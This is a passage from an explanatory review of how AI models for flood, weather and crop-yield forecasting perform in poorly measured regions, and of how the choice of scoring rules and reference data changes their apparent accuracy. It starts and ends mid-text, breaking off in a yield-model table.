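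The difference is largest in lead time. Cohen and colleagues found that version 2's forecasts were not significantly worse than the first version's same-day estimates up to six days ahead in gauged basins, but only one day ahead in ungauged basins. This does not mean the two were equally accurate, although with more than a thousand basins the test should have detected all but small differences. In ungauged basins, version 2's forecast for tomorrow is therefore about as accurate as the first version's estimate for today.

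A second score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), shows what kind of errors remain. It combines the correlation r between predicted and observed flow, the ratio β of their averages and the ratio γ of their variability:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²]

A perfect forecast has a KGE of 1. Always predicting the average flow gives about −0.41 if one counts its correlation as zero, so a KGE slightly above 0 is poor but still better than predicting the average. GraphCast improved the correlation but reduced the variability of the predicted flow. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to training AI weather models to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts because a storm predicted in the wrong place is penalised more than light rain spread over a wide area. The river model therefore has better timing but flatter peaks at long lead times. For flood warnings, flatter peaks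 are a drawback that the NSE partly hides.

Both versions do best in wet, snowy or well-vegetated catchments, which release water slowly, and worst in dry ones, where a single storm can produce most of the flow. In ungauged basins, version 2 improved less where lakes and reservoirs cover more of the land. A likely reason is that dam operators decide when to release water, and satellite rainfall products don't include those decisions.

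### One flood, scored two ways

Calculating F1 requires defining a 10-year flood. Google set two 10-year thresholds at each gauge, one from the measured flows and one from the model's simulated flows. It counted a hit if the measured and simulated flows each passed their own threshold within two days of each other.

In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) objected to both rules. They re-scored the first version's estimates for the current day, using the measured threshold for both series and requiring both to cross it on the same day.

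Suppose a river's 10-year flood is 1,000 m³/s according to measurements but only 700 m³/s in the model's simulation, because the model flattens peaks. The table shows three possible floods. If a series crosses its threshold, it does so on the day of its peak.

| Measured peak | Modelled peak | Google's rules | Li and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 on Wednesday | 760 on Tuesday | Hit | Miss |
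| 1,050 on Wednesday | 1,020 on Tuesday | Hit | Miss and false alarm |
| 950 on Wednesday | 940 on Wednesday | False alarm | Correctly no flood |

In the first row, the model correctly predicted an exceptional flood for this river but underestimated its size by more than a quarter. The forecast gets credit under Google's rules for identifying the flood as exceptional, but is penalised under Li and colleagues' rules for the error in size. In the second row, the size is nearly right, but a one-day timing error counts twice. The third row shows that Google's rules can also be too harsh, since an almost perfect prediction counts as a false alarm.

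A single river has too few extreme floods to give a stable score, so Li and colleagues pooled the floods from all 5,065 basins they examined. Only about 260 of those basins had a 100-year flood in the record. The table gives the share of floods that the model missed and the share of its warnings that were false.

| Flood | Missed, Google's rules | Missed, stricter rules | False warnings, Google's rules | False warnings, stricter rules |
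|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 94% | 68% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 95% | 79% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 94% | 83% | 99% |

Under the stricter rules, the model caught fewer than 6% of 10-year floods, and 7% of its warnings were right. Its warnings were still about 250 times more likely to be right than warnings issued on random days, since a 10-year flood begins on roughly one day in 3,650. But few people would abandon a harvest over a warning with a 7% chance of being right.

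Even under Google's rules, with separate thresholds and a two-day window, the model missed two-thirds of 10-year floods, and about two-thirds of its warnings were false. These figures don't depend on accepting the critique. Google's paper called its subject "extreme" floods but covered them only up to the 10-year level. One defence is that aid plans usually take effect at lower levels. Li and colleagues reply that some plans, including one in Zambia, use a 20-year threshold, and that the size of a flood affects how many people have to leave.

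### Which rules suit an ungauged river

The practical reason for separate thresholds is that in an ungauged basin, the only available warning level may come from the model's own simulation. If the model always predicts 30% too little water, its threshold will also be about 30% too low, and the errors cancel. Google's scoring tests whether this kind of warning works. Li and colleagues accept that forecasters sometimes use model-based thresholds for this reason, but argue that a model should first be shown to match measured floods where measurements exist.

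The right test depends on how people use the forecast. If a service only says that a river will be unusually high, separate thresholds are reasonable. If a government agency supplies the warning level from its own records, as in Google's joint alerts, the predicted flow must be accurate in real units, and measured thresholds are the better test. The same holds for estimating how much land will flood, unless the developers have corrected the bias at that step.

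A flood in Belgium in January 2024 shows how much the choice of thresholds can matter. At the Straimont gauge, the river peaked at 56.5 m³/s during Storm Henk, just above its measured 5-year level of 55.1 m³/s. ECMWF's AIFL model had predicted a peak of about 50 m³/s six days earlier and 55.5 m³/s one day ahead. By measured thresholds, this was a 5-year flood, and the model forecast it very well. But the model's simulated 20-year level at this gauge is about 30% too low, so by its own thresholds the same flow was at least a 20-year flood. *AIFL* presents the case as a successful early warning of "a 20-year flood signal", but residents who prepared for a 20-year flood would have experienced one that is about four times as common.

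ECMWF scored AIFL both ways at 2,003 gauges for 2021 to 2024, counting a hit only when forecast and observed flows crossed the threshold on the same day. With separate thresholds, AIFL detected 14% of 5-year floods, and 14% of its alarms were false. With measured thresholds, it detected 35%, but 63% of its alarms were false. Measured thresholds therefore raised AIFL's recall, whereas recall fell when Google's model was re-scored with measured thresholds and stricter timing.

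The AIFL figures are hard to interpret, however. The paper attributes the low number of false alarms to a positive bias, which makes a model's thresholds too high. Elsewhere it reports that AIFL's thresholds average about 90% of the measured ones, which should produce more alarms. The conclusion states that the model detected a third of 50-year floods, but the results table gives zero under both methods.

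*RiverFormer* (2026), a paper on another river model, uses measured thresholds for a different reason. A model usually reproduces floods from its training years better than new ones. If developers calculate its warning threshold from a simulation of those years, the threshold may be too high for new forecasts to reach. Google avoided this problem in its 2024 test by predicting each year with a model that had not been trained on that year. A live service could still have the problem if it takes its thresholds from a simulation of the training years.

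#### The same-day rule

Requiring a match on the same day is a strict test because Google's method, as *RiverFormer* describes it, compares only the days on which each series rises past its threshold. If a large river rises by 50 m³/s a day and the modeled flow is 60 m³/s too low, the modeled flow crosses the threshold more than a day late and fails the test, even if both series stay above the threshold for the following week. *RiverFormer* instead scores every day separately, so each day on which both flows are above the threshold counts as a match.

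Daily weather products define a day by Coordinated Universal Time, while many gauges use local time, so a storm near midnight can appear on different dates in the two records. AIFL therefore takes each station's time difference as an input.

Li and colleagues are right that a two-day window is too generous for an estimate of the current day. With that window, a modelled flood can count as a hit even if it starts two days late, which is useless to people on a small, fast river. A one-day window would be a sensible compromise. The choice matters because tightening the window from two days to zero cut the median F1 for 5-year floods from about 0.42 to below 0.20, even with Google's separate thresholds.

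Li and colleagues may also have scored the predictions against the wrong days. Duku used the same public data from Google in *Enhancing flood forecasting reliability in data-scarce regions* and found that each prediction is dated one day after the day it refers to. Duku moved the predictions back by a day before scoring them. Li and colleagues adapted Google's evaluation code, which may already make this correction, but the main text of their article does not mention it. If the dates were not corrected, their same-day results make the predictions look less accurate than they are. Anyone could check this, because the data and their code are public.

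Duku's comparison covers 470 gauges in Africa and South America, with measured thresholds and windows of zero, one and two days. It uses the critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Google's model generally did better than GloFAS, and both did worse for rarer floods and in dry regions. A third model, Duku's Bakaano-Hydro, did better than either. It calculates runoff and its path downhill on a 1 km grid, then uses a neural network to estimate river flow from the result. Its same-day scores were similar to Google's with a one-day window.

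This result is weak evidence about ungauged basins, because Duku used a version of Google's model that had trained on all the gauges. Most of the scored years were also in Bakaano-Hydro's training period. Bakaano-Hydro trained on 643 stations, all from the two continents, which may have helped it there. Its advantage over Google's model in the critical success index was statistically significant but small, at most 0.29 standard deviations.

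Li and colleagues also found that Google's model still beat GloFAS under both kinds of threshold. They object that GloFAS is a weak benchmark, since many countries use models tuned to their own rivers. That is a good argument against replacing a national model with Google's, but it matters less on a river without a local model, where the realistic alternative may be GloFAS or no forecast.

Google does not seem to have published a reply, although Li and colleagues thank its researchers for comments on an earlier draft. The critique covers only version 1. The paper on version 2 appeared two months later and does not cite the critique or report flood-detection scores. The flatter peaks that come with GraphCast could make version 2 miss more floods at long lead times under measured thresholds, but the better correlation could offset this.

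### When the training rivers are few or different

Google's tests remove a river from a training set that still contains thousands of others. Funato and Sawada (2025), in *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, tested much smaller training sets. They withheld 17 basins in Japan and trained an LSTM on 3 to 70 others, repeating each size 100 times with a different random selection. They compared the LSTM with their own method, which averages 43 simple hydrological models and then corrects the remaining error. The correction uses reservoir computing, a type of neural network in which only the last layer needs training.

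| Training basins | LSTM, median NSE | Funato and Sawada's method, median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.61 |
| 10 | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| 20 | −0.61 | 0.48 |
| 30 | −1.01 | 0.50 |
| 50 | −0.17 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

When trained on 50 or fewer basins, the LSTM did worse than always predicting the average flow. It also did worse with 30 basins than with 3, which Funato and Sawada attribute to overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in a small sample. Their own method had less to learn from the data because it uses simple hydrological models that already contain rules about how soil stores and releases water.

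The experiment probably put the LSTM at some disadvantage. Funato and Sawada used default settings from earlier work with a much larger dataset, and a smaller network might have overfitted less. They also trained the LSTM from scratch, whereas Google's model has already learned from thousands of rivers before it is applied to a new one. The result therefore shows the risk of training an LSTM on one country's few gauges more than it shows how well Google's model performs there.

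In another test, Funato and Sawada took all the training basins from a single region of Japan. The LSTM and a simpler variant of their own method, which copies settings from the nearest gauged basin, performed worse when the training basins were in the snowy north, probably because both had learned snowmelt patterns that did not apply elsewhere. A global training set dominated by Europe and North America could cause a similar problem in the tropics, although its variety of climates offers some protection.

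The weather inputs can also differ from those in training. ECMWF's work on AIFL partly checks Google's assumption that ERA5-Land resembles live weather forecasts. It compared rainfall on wet days in ERA5-Land with rainfall in ECMWF's one-day forecasts at 2,003 gauged basins. The two distributions differed by 4.5% of average wet-day rainfall in the median basin, but by more than 11.9% in a tenth of basins. The larger differences were more common in Africa and South America than in Europe or North America.

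After training AIFL on ERA5-Land, ECMWF trained it further on four years of real forecasts. The average KGE rose from 0.21 to 0.44, mostly because scores improved in the worst basins, while the score in the typical basin fell very slightly. The score fell by more than 0.1 in 22.7% of basins. All the basins tested had gauges in the original training data, so the test does not show whether the further training helps in basins without gauges.

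AIFL's forecasts also get worse quickly as lead time increases, with a median NSE below zero beyond five days. AIFL uses a single weather forecast and was trained only on forecasts one day ahead, whereas Google's model combines several weather products. At 1,218 shared gauges, AIFL had a median NSE of 0.52, compared with 0.62 for Google's first version, although AIFL had the higher KGE at 43% of those gauges.

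A national service with its own historical river records can adapt a global model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on those records. This doesn't require live measurements. In *Fine Flood Forecasts*, Ryd and Nearing (2025) trained an LSTM on 6,375 basins and then fine-tuned it separately on each of 159 randomly chosen ones. Fine-tuning raised the median NSE from 0.58 to 0.63 and the mean from 0.47 to 0.54. Models trained on one basin alone had a median of 0.54.

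The gains from fine-tuning tended to be larger where the global model had done badly, but this pattern explained only 11% of the variation between basins. Fine-tuning eight global models on each basin gave 1,272 cases, and the forecast got worse in 22% of them. A forecasting service would therefore need to hold back some of its records to check whether fine-tuning helped, which is difficult if it has only a few years of data.

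The global training set already included all 159 basins, so the experiment measures the benefit of specialising the model in a river it was already trained on. A service with unpublished records might gain more, because its data would be new to the model. None of these experiments adds a handful of rivers from a poorly covered region to a global model and then tests it on that region's other rivers. Such a test would show whether a national service could use its few records to improve forecasts for rivers it has never measured.

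## AI weather forecasts where stations are few

GraphCast's weather forecasts accounted for all of the improvement from Google's first river model to its second when forecasting seven days ahead in ungauged basins. But GraphCast also has to forecast for regions with few weather stations, and its training data for those regions come largely from a physical model.

### Trained and graded on a reconstruction

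GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one for the present and one for six hours earlier, and predicts the snapshot six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as its newest input and repeats the process, taking 40 steps to produce a ten-day forecast. Google DeepMind trained it on decades of ERA5 data by reducing the squared difference between each predicted snapshot and the ERA5 snapshot for the same time. ECMWF trains its own AI model, AIFS, in much the same way.

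Training treats every ERA5 value as equally accurate, however few stations contributed to it. If the physical model used to produce ERA5 simulates the Congo Basin as too dry, GraphCast lowers its training error by doing the same. ECMWF estimates ERA5's uncertainty by producing the dataset several times with slightly different inputs. Schoeller (2026) notes that this uncertainty varies greatly with the quality and amount of observations. A network trained only on the best estimate receives no information about this uncertainty.

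Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that training neglects poorly observed regions because well-observed ones dominate the total error. That seems wrong as stated. ERA5 has a value everywhere, and developers usually weight each grid cell by its area, so a square kilometre of Chad counts as much as one of France. Training could still favour the middle latitudes because temperature and pressure vary more there, so errors are larger and reducing them lowers the total more.

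Researchers also often treat ERA5 as the truth when they score the forecasts. The usual alternative is ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the present atmosphere from which ECMWF's forecasts start. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted how often the temperature near the ground in 2022, according to each dataset, exceeded the ERA5 record for 1979 to 2017 in each land grid cell. ERA5 had 622,799 record-breaking cases and the analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both, even though both products come from ECMWF and use many of the same observations. The analysis was also cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics, where temperatures vary so little that a small offset can decide whether a day breaks a record.

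The dataset used to score forecasts can reverse their ranking. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022. When they scored temperature against ERA5, all four AI ensembles did better than the physical one. Against the operational analysis, three of them had a CRPS (lower is better) 43% to 61% higher than the physical ensemble's two days ahead, while the CRPS of the fourth, Google's WeatherNext 2, was 31% lower. Those three were trained on ERA5 and started from it. Google had fine-tuned WeatherNext 2 on the operational analysis and started its forecasts from that, so each AI model did well against the data used to train and start it.

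### Rich countries and poor countries

Linsenmeier and Shrader found in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* that a seven-day temperature forecast for a high-income country is on average more accurate than a one-day forecast for a low-income country. They studied forecasts from physical models, which have improved steadily since 1985 without closing the gap.

AI models appear to show the opposite pattern, with larger errors in richer territories at longer lead times. In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) compared 2020 forecasts from six models, including GraphCast, with the ERA5 reanalysis and grouped the errors by the World Bank's four income classes. They scored temperature about 1.5 km above sea level and the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. Twelve hours ahead, four of the six models generally had their largest errors in low-income territories. From 48 hours on, every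 model's error rose with income, and the difference between income classes grew with lead time. Masi and Balestriero call this a "bias against high income countries".

Much of the conflict disappears when raw error is separated from skill, meaning improvement over always predicting the seasonal average. Suppose temperatures typically differ from that average by 5°C in a mid-latitude city and 1.5°C in a tropical one, and a forecast's typical error is 2°C in the mid-latitude city and 1.2°C in the tropical one. The forecast's raw error is smaller in the tropics, but it removes only 36% of the seasonal average's squared error there, compared with 84% in the mid-latitude city.

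The difference in raw error grows with lead time. As a forecast loses information, the best guess becomes the seasonal average, and the typical error approaches 5°C in the mid-latitude city and 1.5°C in the one near the equator. Most high-income countries lie in the middle latitudes, so raw error at long lead times would rise with income even if a model served every country equally well. Masi and Balestriero's result is therefore weak evidence that AI forecasts are worse for rich countries. Linsenmeier and Shrader's finding makes most sense if it refers to skill, because the raw error of a seven-day forecast in Europe would normally exceed that of a one-day forecast near the equator.

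*SAFE* does not measure errors in ERA5 itself. The AI models started from ERA5, and Masi and Balestriero scored them against ERA5, so the models' error at hour zero was zero everywhere. If ERA5 had the temperature over Niger wrong by 2°C, the score would not include that mistake. The larger errors in poor countries at 12 hours must then come from something else, perhaps tropical thunderstorms that grow within hours.

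Linsenmeier and Shrader attribute the gap they found to two causes. Weather is harder to predict in some regions than in others, and poorer countries have fewer ground stations and weather balloons, which also report less regularly. New stations could therefore close only part of the gap.

A comparison that includes AIFS supports the idea that predictability plays a role. Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma (2026), in *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?*, compared AIFS with three physical models from September 2024 to November 2025. They used the correlation between forecast and outcome, which does not depend on how strongly the local weather varies. Their main reference was a Japanese reanalysis rather than data from AIFS's own developer. Three days ahead, correlations for temperature and wind were highest in the middle and high latitudes, and those for tropical rain were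 much lower, even with the best model for each location.

AIFS was the most skilful of the four for temperature, rain and wind at every lead time. In the tropics, it explained more than three times as much of the variation in daily rainfall as GEFS, the American ensemble, but GEFS ranked last overall and AIFS's share could still be small. AIFS's rainfall forecasts also varied less as lead time increased, the same smoothing that flattens flood peaks in Google's river forecasts.

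### Who gains when AI replaces a physical model?

Forecasts could remain worse in poor countries even if AI improved them as much there as elsewhere. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a comparison of AIFS with ECMWF's physical model in which forecasts improved more in richer and more densely populated regions. ECMWF then ran its own check, inspired by a fairness study by Olivetti and Messori.

In *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) calculated the error of near-surface temperature forecasts at every grid point over summer 2025. They counted the points where AIFS did better than the physical model, first over the whole area and then only over land, low-lying land, cities or places with high GDP per head. The cutoff for high GDP per head works out at about $8,100 a year, adjusted for purchasing power.

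AIFS did better than the physical model at most points. In the northern hemisphere, its advantage depended mainly on altitude, with better results over flat areas. In the southern hemisphere, it depended mainly on whether a point was land or sea. The links with GDP and cities were weaker and seemed to follow the results for land in general. In the north, AIFS beat the physical model at a somewhat smaller share of high-GDP points than of all points, the opposite of what Mozaffari and colleagues describe.

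This is reassuring only for the middle latitudes, because Ben Bouallègue and colleagues left out the tropics, where most low-income countries are. They also used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. They suggest that results were better over flat land because it has more stations, and they plan to group the results by observation density, which would test this explanation directly. Counting the points where AIFS does better ignores the size of each gain, so a region where it is slightly better everywhere gets the same score as one where it is much better everywhere.

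### Stations in Africa, and four regions of Brazil

Ciira wa Maina and co-workers at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya ran GraphCast for Africa and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 weather stations. Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss supercomputing centre where they ran it, reports that rainfall and temperature errors were about twice those typical for Europe. For temperature, the gap is even larger relative to normal variation, because temperatures vary less in the tropics.

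In *SAFE*, by contrast, low-income countries had the smaller raw errors in forecasts more than two days ahead. This difference suggests that checking forecasts against ERA5 misses much of the error in Africa. Maina makes a similar point, blaming training data that miss local weather patterns, and wants to fine-tune the model on African records.

However, part of the error comes from comparing a station with a grid cell about 28 km wide. A valley station can be several degrees warmer than the average of its cell, and a thunderstorm can soak one gauge while most of the cell stays dry. This mismatch also affects Europe, but probably less, because more of Europe's rain falls from broad weather fronts. The European figure is also a typical value, so the factor of two is approximate. Scoring ERA5 against the same African stations would show how much of GraphCast's error was already in its training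 data.

Such tests remain rare. In May 2026, Edris, McGovern and Hickey wrote in *Prediction of Drought and Flash Drought in Africa at the Seasonal-to-Subseasonal Scale* that it was still unclear whether models such as GraphCast and AIFS keep their skill in Africa.

*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (Rowell and Kupssinskü, 2026) compares GraphCast with ECMWF's physical model in four 10-by-10-degree regions. The comparison covers four months between March 2024 and January 2025 and scores both models against ECMWF's operational analysis, not against station observations. GraphCast generally had the smaller error, including in the tropical regions.

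The large exception was the temperate south in July. The table shows how much larger or smaller GraphCast's error there was than the physical model's.

| Lead time | Pressure pattern, 5.5 km up | Temperature, 1.5 km up | Humidity, 1.5 km up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −6% | +8% | +17% |
| 2 days | +30% | −17% | −20% |
| 5 days | +52% | +3% | −5% |
| 7 days | +7% | −12% | −3% |
| 10 days | −9% | −24% | −19% |

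Rowell and Kupssinskü attribute the 52% to fast-moving winter storms and cold fronts, whose positions GraphCast seems to forecast poorly. They call the problem systematic, but a single July contains only a few such storms and fronts. Temperature forecasts for the same region stayed about as good as the physical model's, which is a little odd because temperature and pressure change together when a front passes.

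The result shows that a model can forecast well on average over the world, or even over Brazil, and still fail severely in one area for several days. It does not support a general rule that AI forecasts fail in the tropics. But in the Amazon, where few stations correct ECMWF's analysis, GraphCast's good scores mostly show that its forecasts match that analysis.

### Rain forecasts trained on satellite measurements

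Google's Global MetNet avoids much of this dependence on reanalysis. It forecasts rain worldwide for the next 12 hours, in 15-minute steps on a grid of about 5 km. Ordinary short-range systems extrapolate from ground radar, which most of Africa lacks. Global MetNet instead uses images from geostationary weather satellites and ECMWF's physics-based forecasts (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025, *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting*).

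Agrawal and colleagues trained the model by comparing its output with rain measurements from CORRA, a NASA product that combines a radar in orbit with a sensor that picks up microwaves from rain. The radar passes over a place only about every two and a half days, which is too seldom for live input but enough for training. They also trained the model on ground radar from the US, Europe and Japan, and on the satellite rainfall product IMERG.

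A test of Global MetNet from June 2023 to May 2024 used the critical success index, the score Duku used for floods. For most lead times and rain intensities, Global MetNet scored at least as high in the tropics and the Global South as ECMWF's physical model did in the middle latitudes and the Global North. This is strong evidence that useful short-range rain forecasts are possible in places that lack ground radar.

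Some of Global MetNet's margin over ECMWF comes from speed. ECMWF's forecast takes hours to produce, so someone who wants to know about rain in the next hour has to use the seventh hour of an older run. Global MetNet produces a forecast in under a minute. This speed helps users, but it makes the comparison a poor measure of how well each model represents tropical storms.

It is easier for forecasts in regions with few stations to match ECMWF's scores in rich countries than to match the best forecasts available in those countries. A version of Global MetNet that also received ground radar data performed better in the US and other places with radar, and the same elsewhere. If everyone used the best version for their location, people in countries with radar coverage would still get better forecasts than people elsewhere.

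The scores for Africa, India and Brazil are measured against CORRA, which was also a training target. CORRA is at least a measurement, but its radar cannot detect rain all the way to the ground and can miss what happens in the lowest layer of air. Agrawal and colleagues could check forecasts against ground radar in the US, Europe and Japan, where a version of the model that received no radar input still scored better than the physical models at every lead time. That suggests the model learned more than the peculiarities of one satellite's data, although its training had included radar from the same three regions.

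Global MetNet estimates a probability for each rain intensity, but Agrawal and colleagues converted these probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts using thresholds chosen to maximise the critical success index. The resulting forecasts predict heavy rain too often. They argue that too many warnings are better than too few, but that depends on how much harm each false alarm does. Scores for the yes-or-no forecasts don't show whether the underlying probabilities are calibrated.

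### Are the probabilities right in the tropics?

GraphCast and the version of AIFS in ECMWF's comparison each produce a single forecast. Newer AI systems produce an ensemble of forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast generates each ensemble member from random noise, and Google trained WeatherNext 2 directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and GenCast on near-surface temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. At three days, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than ECMWF's physical ensemble, and GenCast's was 17% lower. The physical ensemble was overconfident, and at short lead times its members spread only 65% to 70% as widely as they should have, given its errors. The AI ensembles had close to the right spread and were also nearly calibrated for heat records. The number of records that occurred was about 97% of the number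 implied by WeatherNext 2's probabilities and 148% of the number implied by the physical ensemble's.

These calibration figures all pool land across the world, so opposite errors in different regions could cancel out. Wessel and colleagues break down the accuracy scores by region. WeatherNext 2 improved the CRPS almost everywhere except in part of western Central Africa, and GenCast did worse than the physical ensemble in parts of Central Africa and South America. Both AI ensembles predicted the chance of extreme heat better than the physical one on every continent, but Africa had some of the smallest gains.

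A standard statistical correction of the physical ensemble helped even less in Africa. It improved forecasts of extreme heat there by only 2% to 3%, compared with about 14% for forecasts of heat records worldwide. These regional figures depend heavily on which heatwaves happened in one year.

Wessel and colleagues' check against 5,778 real stations is the most informative one for places with few stations. The table gives the share of heat records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble.

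| Ensemble | Scored against ECMWF's analysis | Scored against stations |
|---|---|---|
| AI (GenCast and WeatherNext 2) | 9–21% | 50–52% |
| ECMWF's physical ensemble | 39–45% | 62–63% |

The AI ensembles still performed better, but they missed half of the records that thermometers measured. In those cases, none of GenCast's 56 members or WeatherNext 2's 64 predicted a record, so someone reading the forecast literally would have seen no chance of one. The station figures are for forecasts three to three and a half days ahead, while the other figures cover half a day to five days.

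Much of the difference probably comes from using a grid cell to forecast for a single point, as in the African test. A weather service with a long record from a station there can correct for this, because it can learn, for example, that the site is usually two degrees hotter than its cell. Without a station, it can't learn the correction, and a forecast that is well calibrated for the cell may be badly calibrated for a village inside it.

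Wessel and colleagues also used a station's data for a given month and hour only if there were at least 400 observations from at least 20 years. This threshold is sensible for defining a record, but it excludes stations with short or interrupted histories, which are common in the regions where calibration is most uncertain.

### Weather beyond the record

A forecast can fall outside the range of an AI model's training data because the place is unfamiliar or because the weather is more extreme than any that happened there during training. Zhongwei Zhang and co-workers tested the second case in a study published in *Science Advances* in April 2026 and described by Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. They took the records set in each ERA5 grid cell between 1979 and 2017 and examined the cases that broke them in 2020, including about 160,000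 for heat, 33,000 for cold and 53,000 for wind.

GraphCast and another AI model had smaller errors than ECMWF's single physical forecast over all weather that year, but for record-breaking weather the physical forecast was better than all three AI models tested. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

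Later work has weakened the conclusion that AI models cannot forecast conditions beyond those in their training data. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 36, 38 and 43°C are equally likely, the best forecast by that measure is 39°C, which is 4°C too low when the temperature reaches 43°C. Testing only on days that turned out to be extreme guarantees this kind of error, and the error grows as the selected days get more extreme. The physical model simulates one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it predicts 43°C more often, including on days that don't get that hot.

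In a follow-up study, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other AI models with the physical model for 2022 and found that the ranking depended on the score. The physical model tended to do better when they counted only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and the physical model by predicting records that did not happen.

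One of those scores can also penalise a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss. That is the wrong balance for a heat warning if missing a deadly day is worse than issuing an unnecessary alert.

Biegert and colleagues traced most of the difference to miscalibration. The AI models distinguished dangerous days from ordinary ones about as well as physics-based models did, but their predicted temperatures were not extreme enough, which a statistical correction can fix. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that after such a correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. But the correction relies on past outcomes at each location, so in a region without stations, a weather service could fit it only to a reconstruction of past weather.

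AI ensembles can give a record some probability even when their average forecast stays below it. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on records broken in 2022. For forecasts two days ahead, scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles improved on the physical ensemble by 18% to 34% in a version of the CRPS that covers only temperatures above the old heat record. When they raised the threshold by twice the typical year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, the improvement rose to between 55% and 62%. Results for wind were mixed.

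The larger figure warrants caution because only 28 cases in the whole dataset went that far beyond a heat record, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the AI ensembles' advantage there came from giving less probability to extreme heat that never arrived. The physical ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, while WeatherNext 2 predicted it about a third less often than it occurred. In the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were worse than the physical ensemble's.

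Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that when a local record is broken, a global model's training data may already include similar temperatures from elsewhere. London broke its local record when it reached 40°C in July 2022, but such afternoons are common in ERA5's data for southern Spain. A humid lowland near the equator has fewer counterparts, because most of the hotter places in the training data are deserts. Unprecedented heat is emerging fastest in the tropics, where natural variation is small, so the records for which other places provide the least useful training data may be among those broken most often.

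## Crop yield and drought models where field data are scarce

A harvest forecast inherits the errors of its weather data, which often come from ERA5. It must also estimate how crops responded to that weather, usually without information on what farmers planted, when they planted it or how much fertiliser they used. Process models do this by simulating plant growth, while machine-learning models relate weather and satellite data to past reported yields.

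### From weather to tonnes per hectare

LPJmL is a global process model. For each simulated day, it calculates photosynthesis and respiration from the weather and divides the new growth among the parts of the plant. At maturity, it converts the carbon in the harvested part into a yield. Dry maize is about 45% carbon and harvested maize is about 85% dry matter, so 153 grams of carbon per square metre correspond to 153 / (0.45 × 0.85) = 400 grams of maize, or 4 tonnes per hectare.

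The model adds up each day's temperature above a base level, and the simulated plant matures when the total reaches a set value. If each day adds 16 degrees, a quick variety that needs 1,120 degree-days matures after 70 days, and a slow one that needs 1,760 matures after 110. A dry spell from day 75 to day 90 could ruin the slow variety's grain but would come too late to harm the quick one. A model with the wrong variety or planting date can therefore predict a failed harvest where farmers had a good one, or the reverse, as happened with Malawi's drought insurance in 2016.

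The soil setting matters in a similar way. If a crop uses 5 mm of water a day, soil that stores 60 mm can supply it for 12 rainless days, and soil that stores 120 mm can supply it for 24. *From rows to yields* (2026), a paper on yield forecasting in South Africa, argues that uncertainty about such settings limits the use of process models where data are sparse.

A machine-learning model needs fewer settings, but it needs data from many past harvests. Each training example pairs a season's inputs for a district, such as monthly rainfall and satellite measurements of greenness, with the yield the government later reported.

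| Local information | Use in a process model | Use in a machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Sets how fast the plant develops | Input, but often missing |
| Planting date | Starts the simulation | Selects which months of weather to use |
| Soil | Sets how much water the plant can draw on | Input |
| Map of cropland (crop mask) | Selects which grid cells to count | Selects which satellite pixels to average |
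| Reported yields | Correct the simulated yields | Provide the values to learn from |

*Maize yield prediction using machine learning*, a literature review, found that few studies include the maize variety as an input. Leaving out the variety can make predictions worse. In *Deployment-oriented evaluation of stage-specific information for rice yield prediction*, which covers southern China, a variety's past yield was the most influential input in two versions of the model.

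### Testing on withheld years

*CY-Bench* (Kallenberg, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset for comparing yield models. It combines official yields of maize in 38 countries and wheat in 29 with weather, soil and satellite data. Thirteen of the countries are in Africa, but the dataset has no maize yields for Uganda or Tanzania. Each yield is an average for a district, province or similar unit.

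Randomly splitting such data into training and test sets overstates a model's accuracy. A drought usually reduces yields in many neighbouring districts at once, so a model tested on one district may have been trained on data from the same drought in another. The dataset's developers therefore recommend withholding whole years for testing.

Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*, tested LPJmL and 16 data-driven models on the last five years available in each country. They trained the data-driven models separately for each country and used only earlier years to forecast each harvest. Their baseline extends the trend in a district's yields, or uses the district's average if there is no clear trend. The table gives medians across countries for this baseline, LPJmL and two AI models already trained on unrelated tables of data.

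| Crop | Model | Typical error, % of average yield | Correlation across districts | Correlation across years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | Trend or average | 25.4 | 0.71 | −0.27 |
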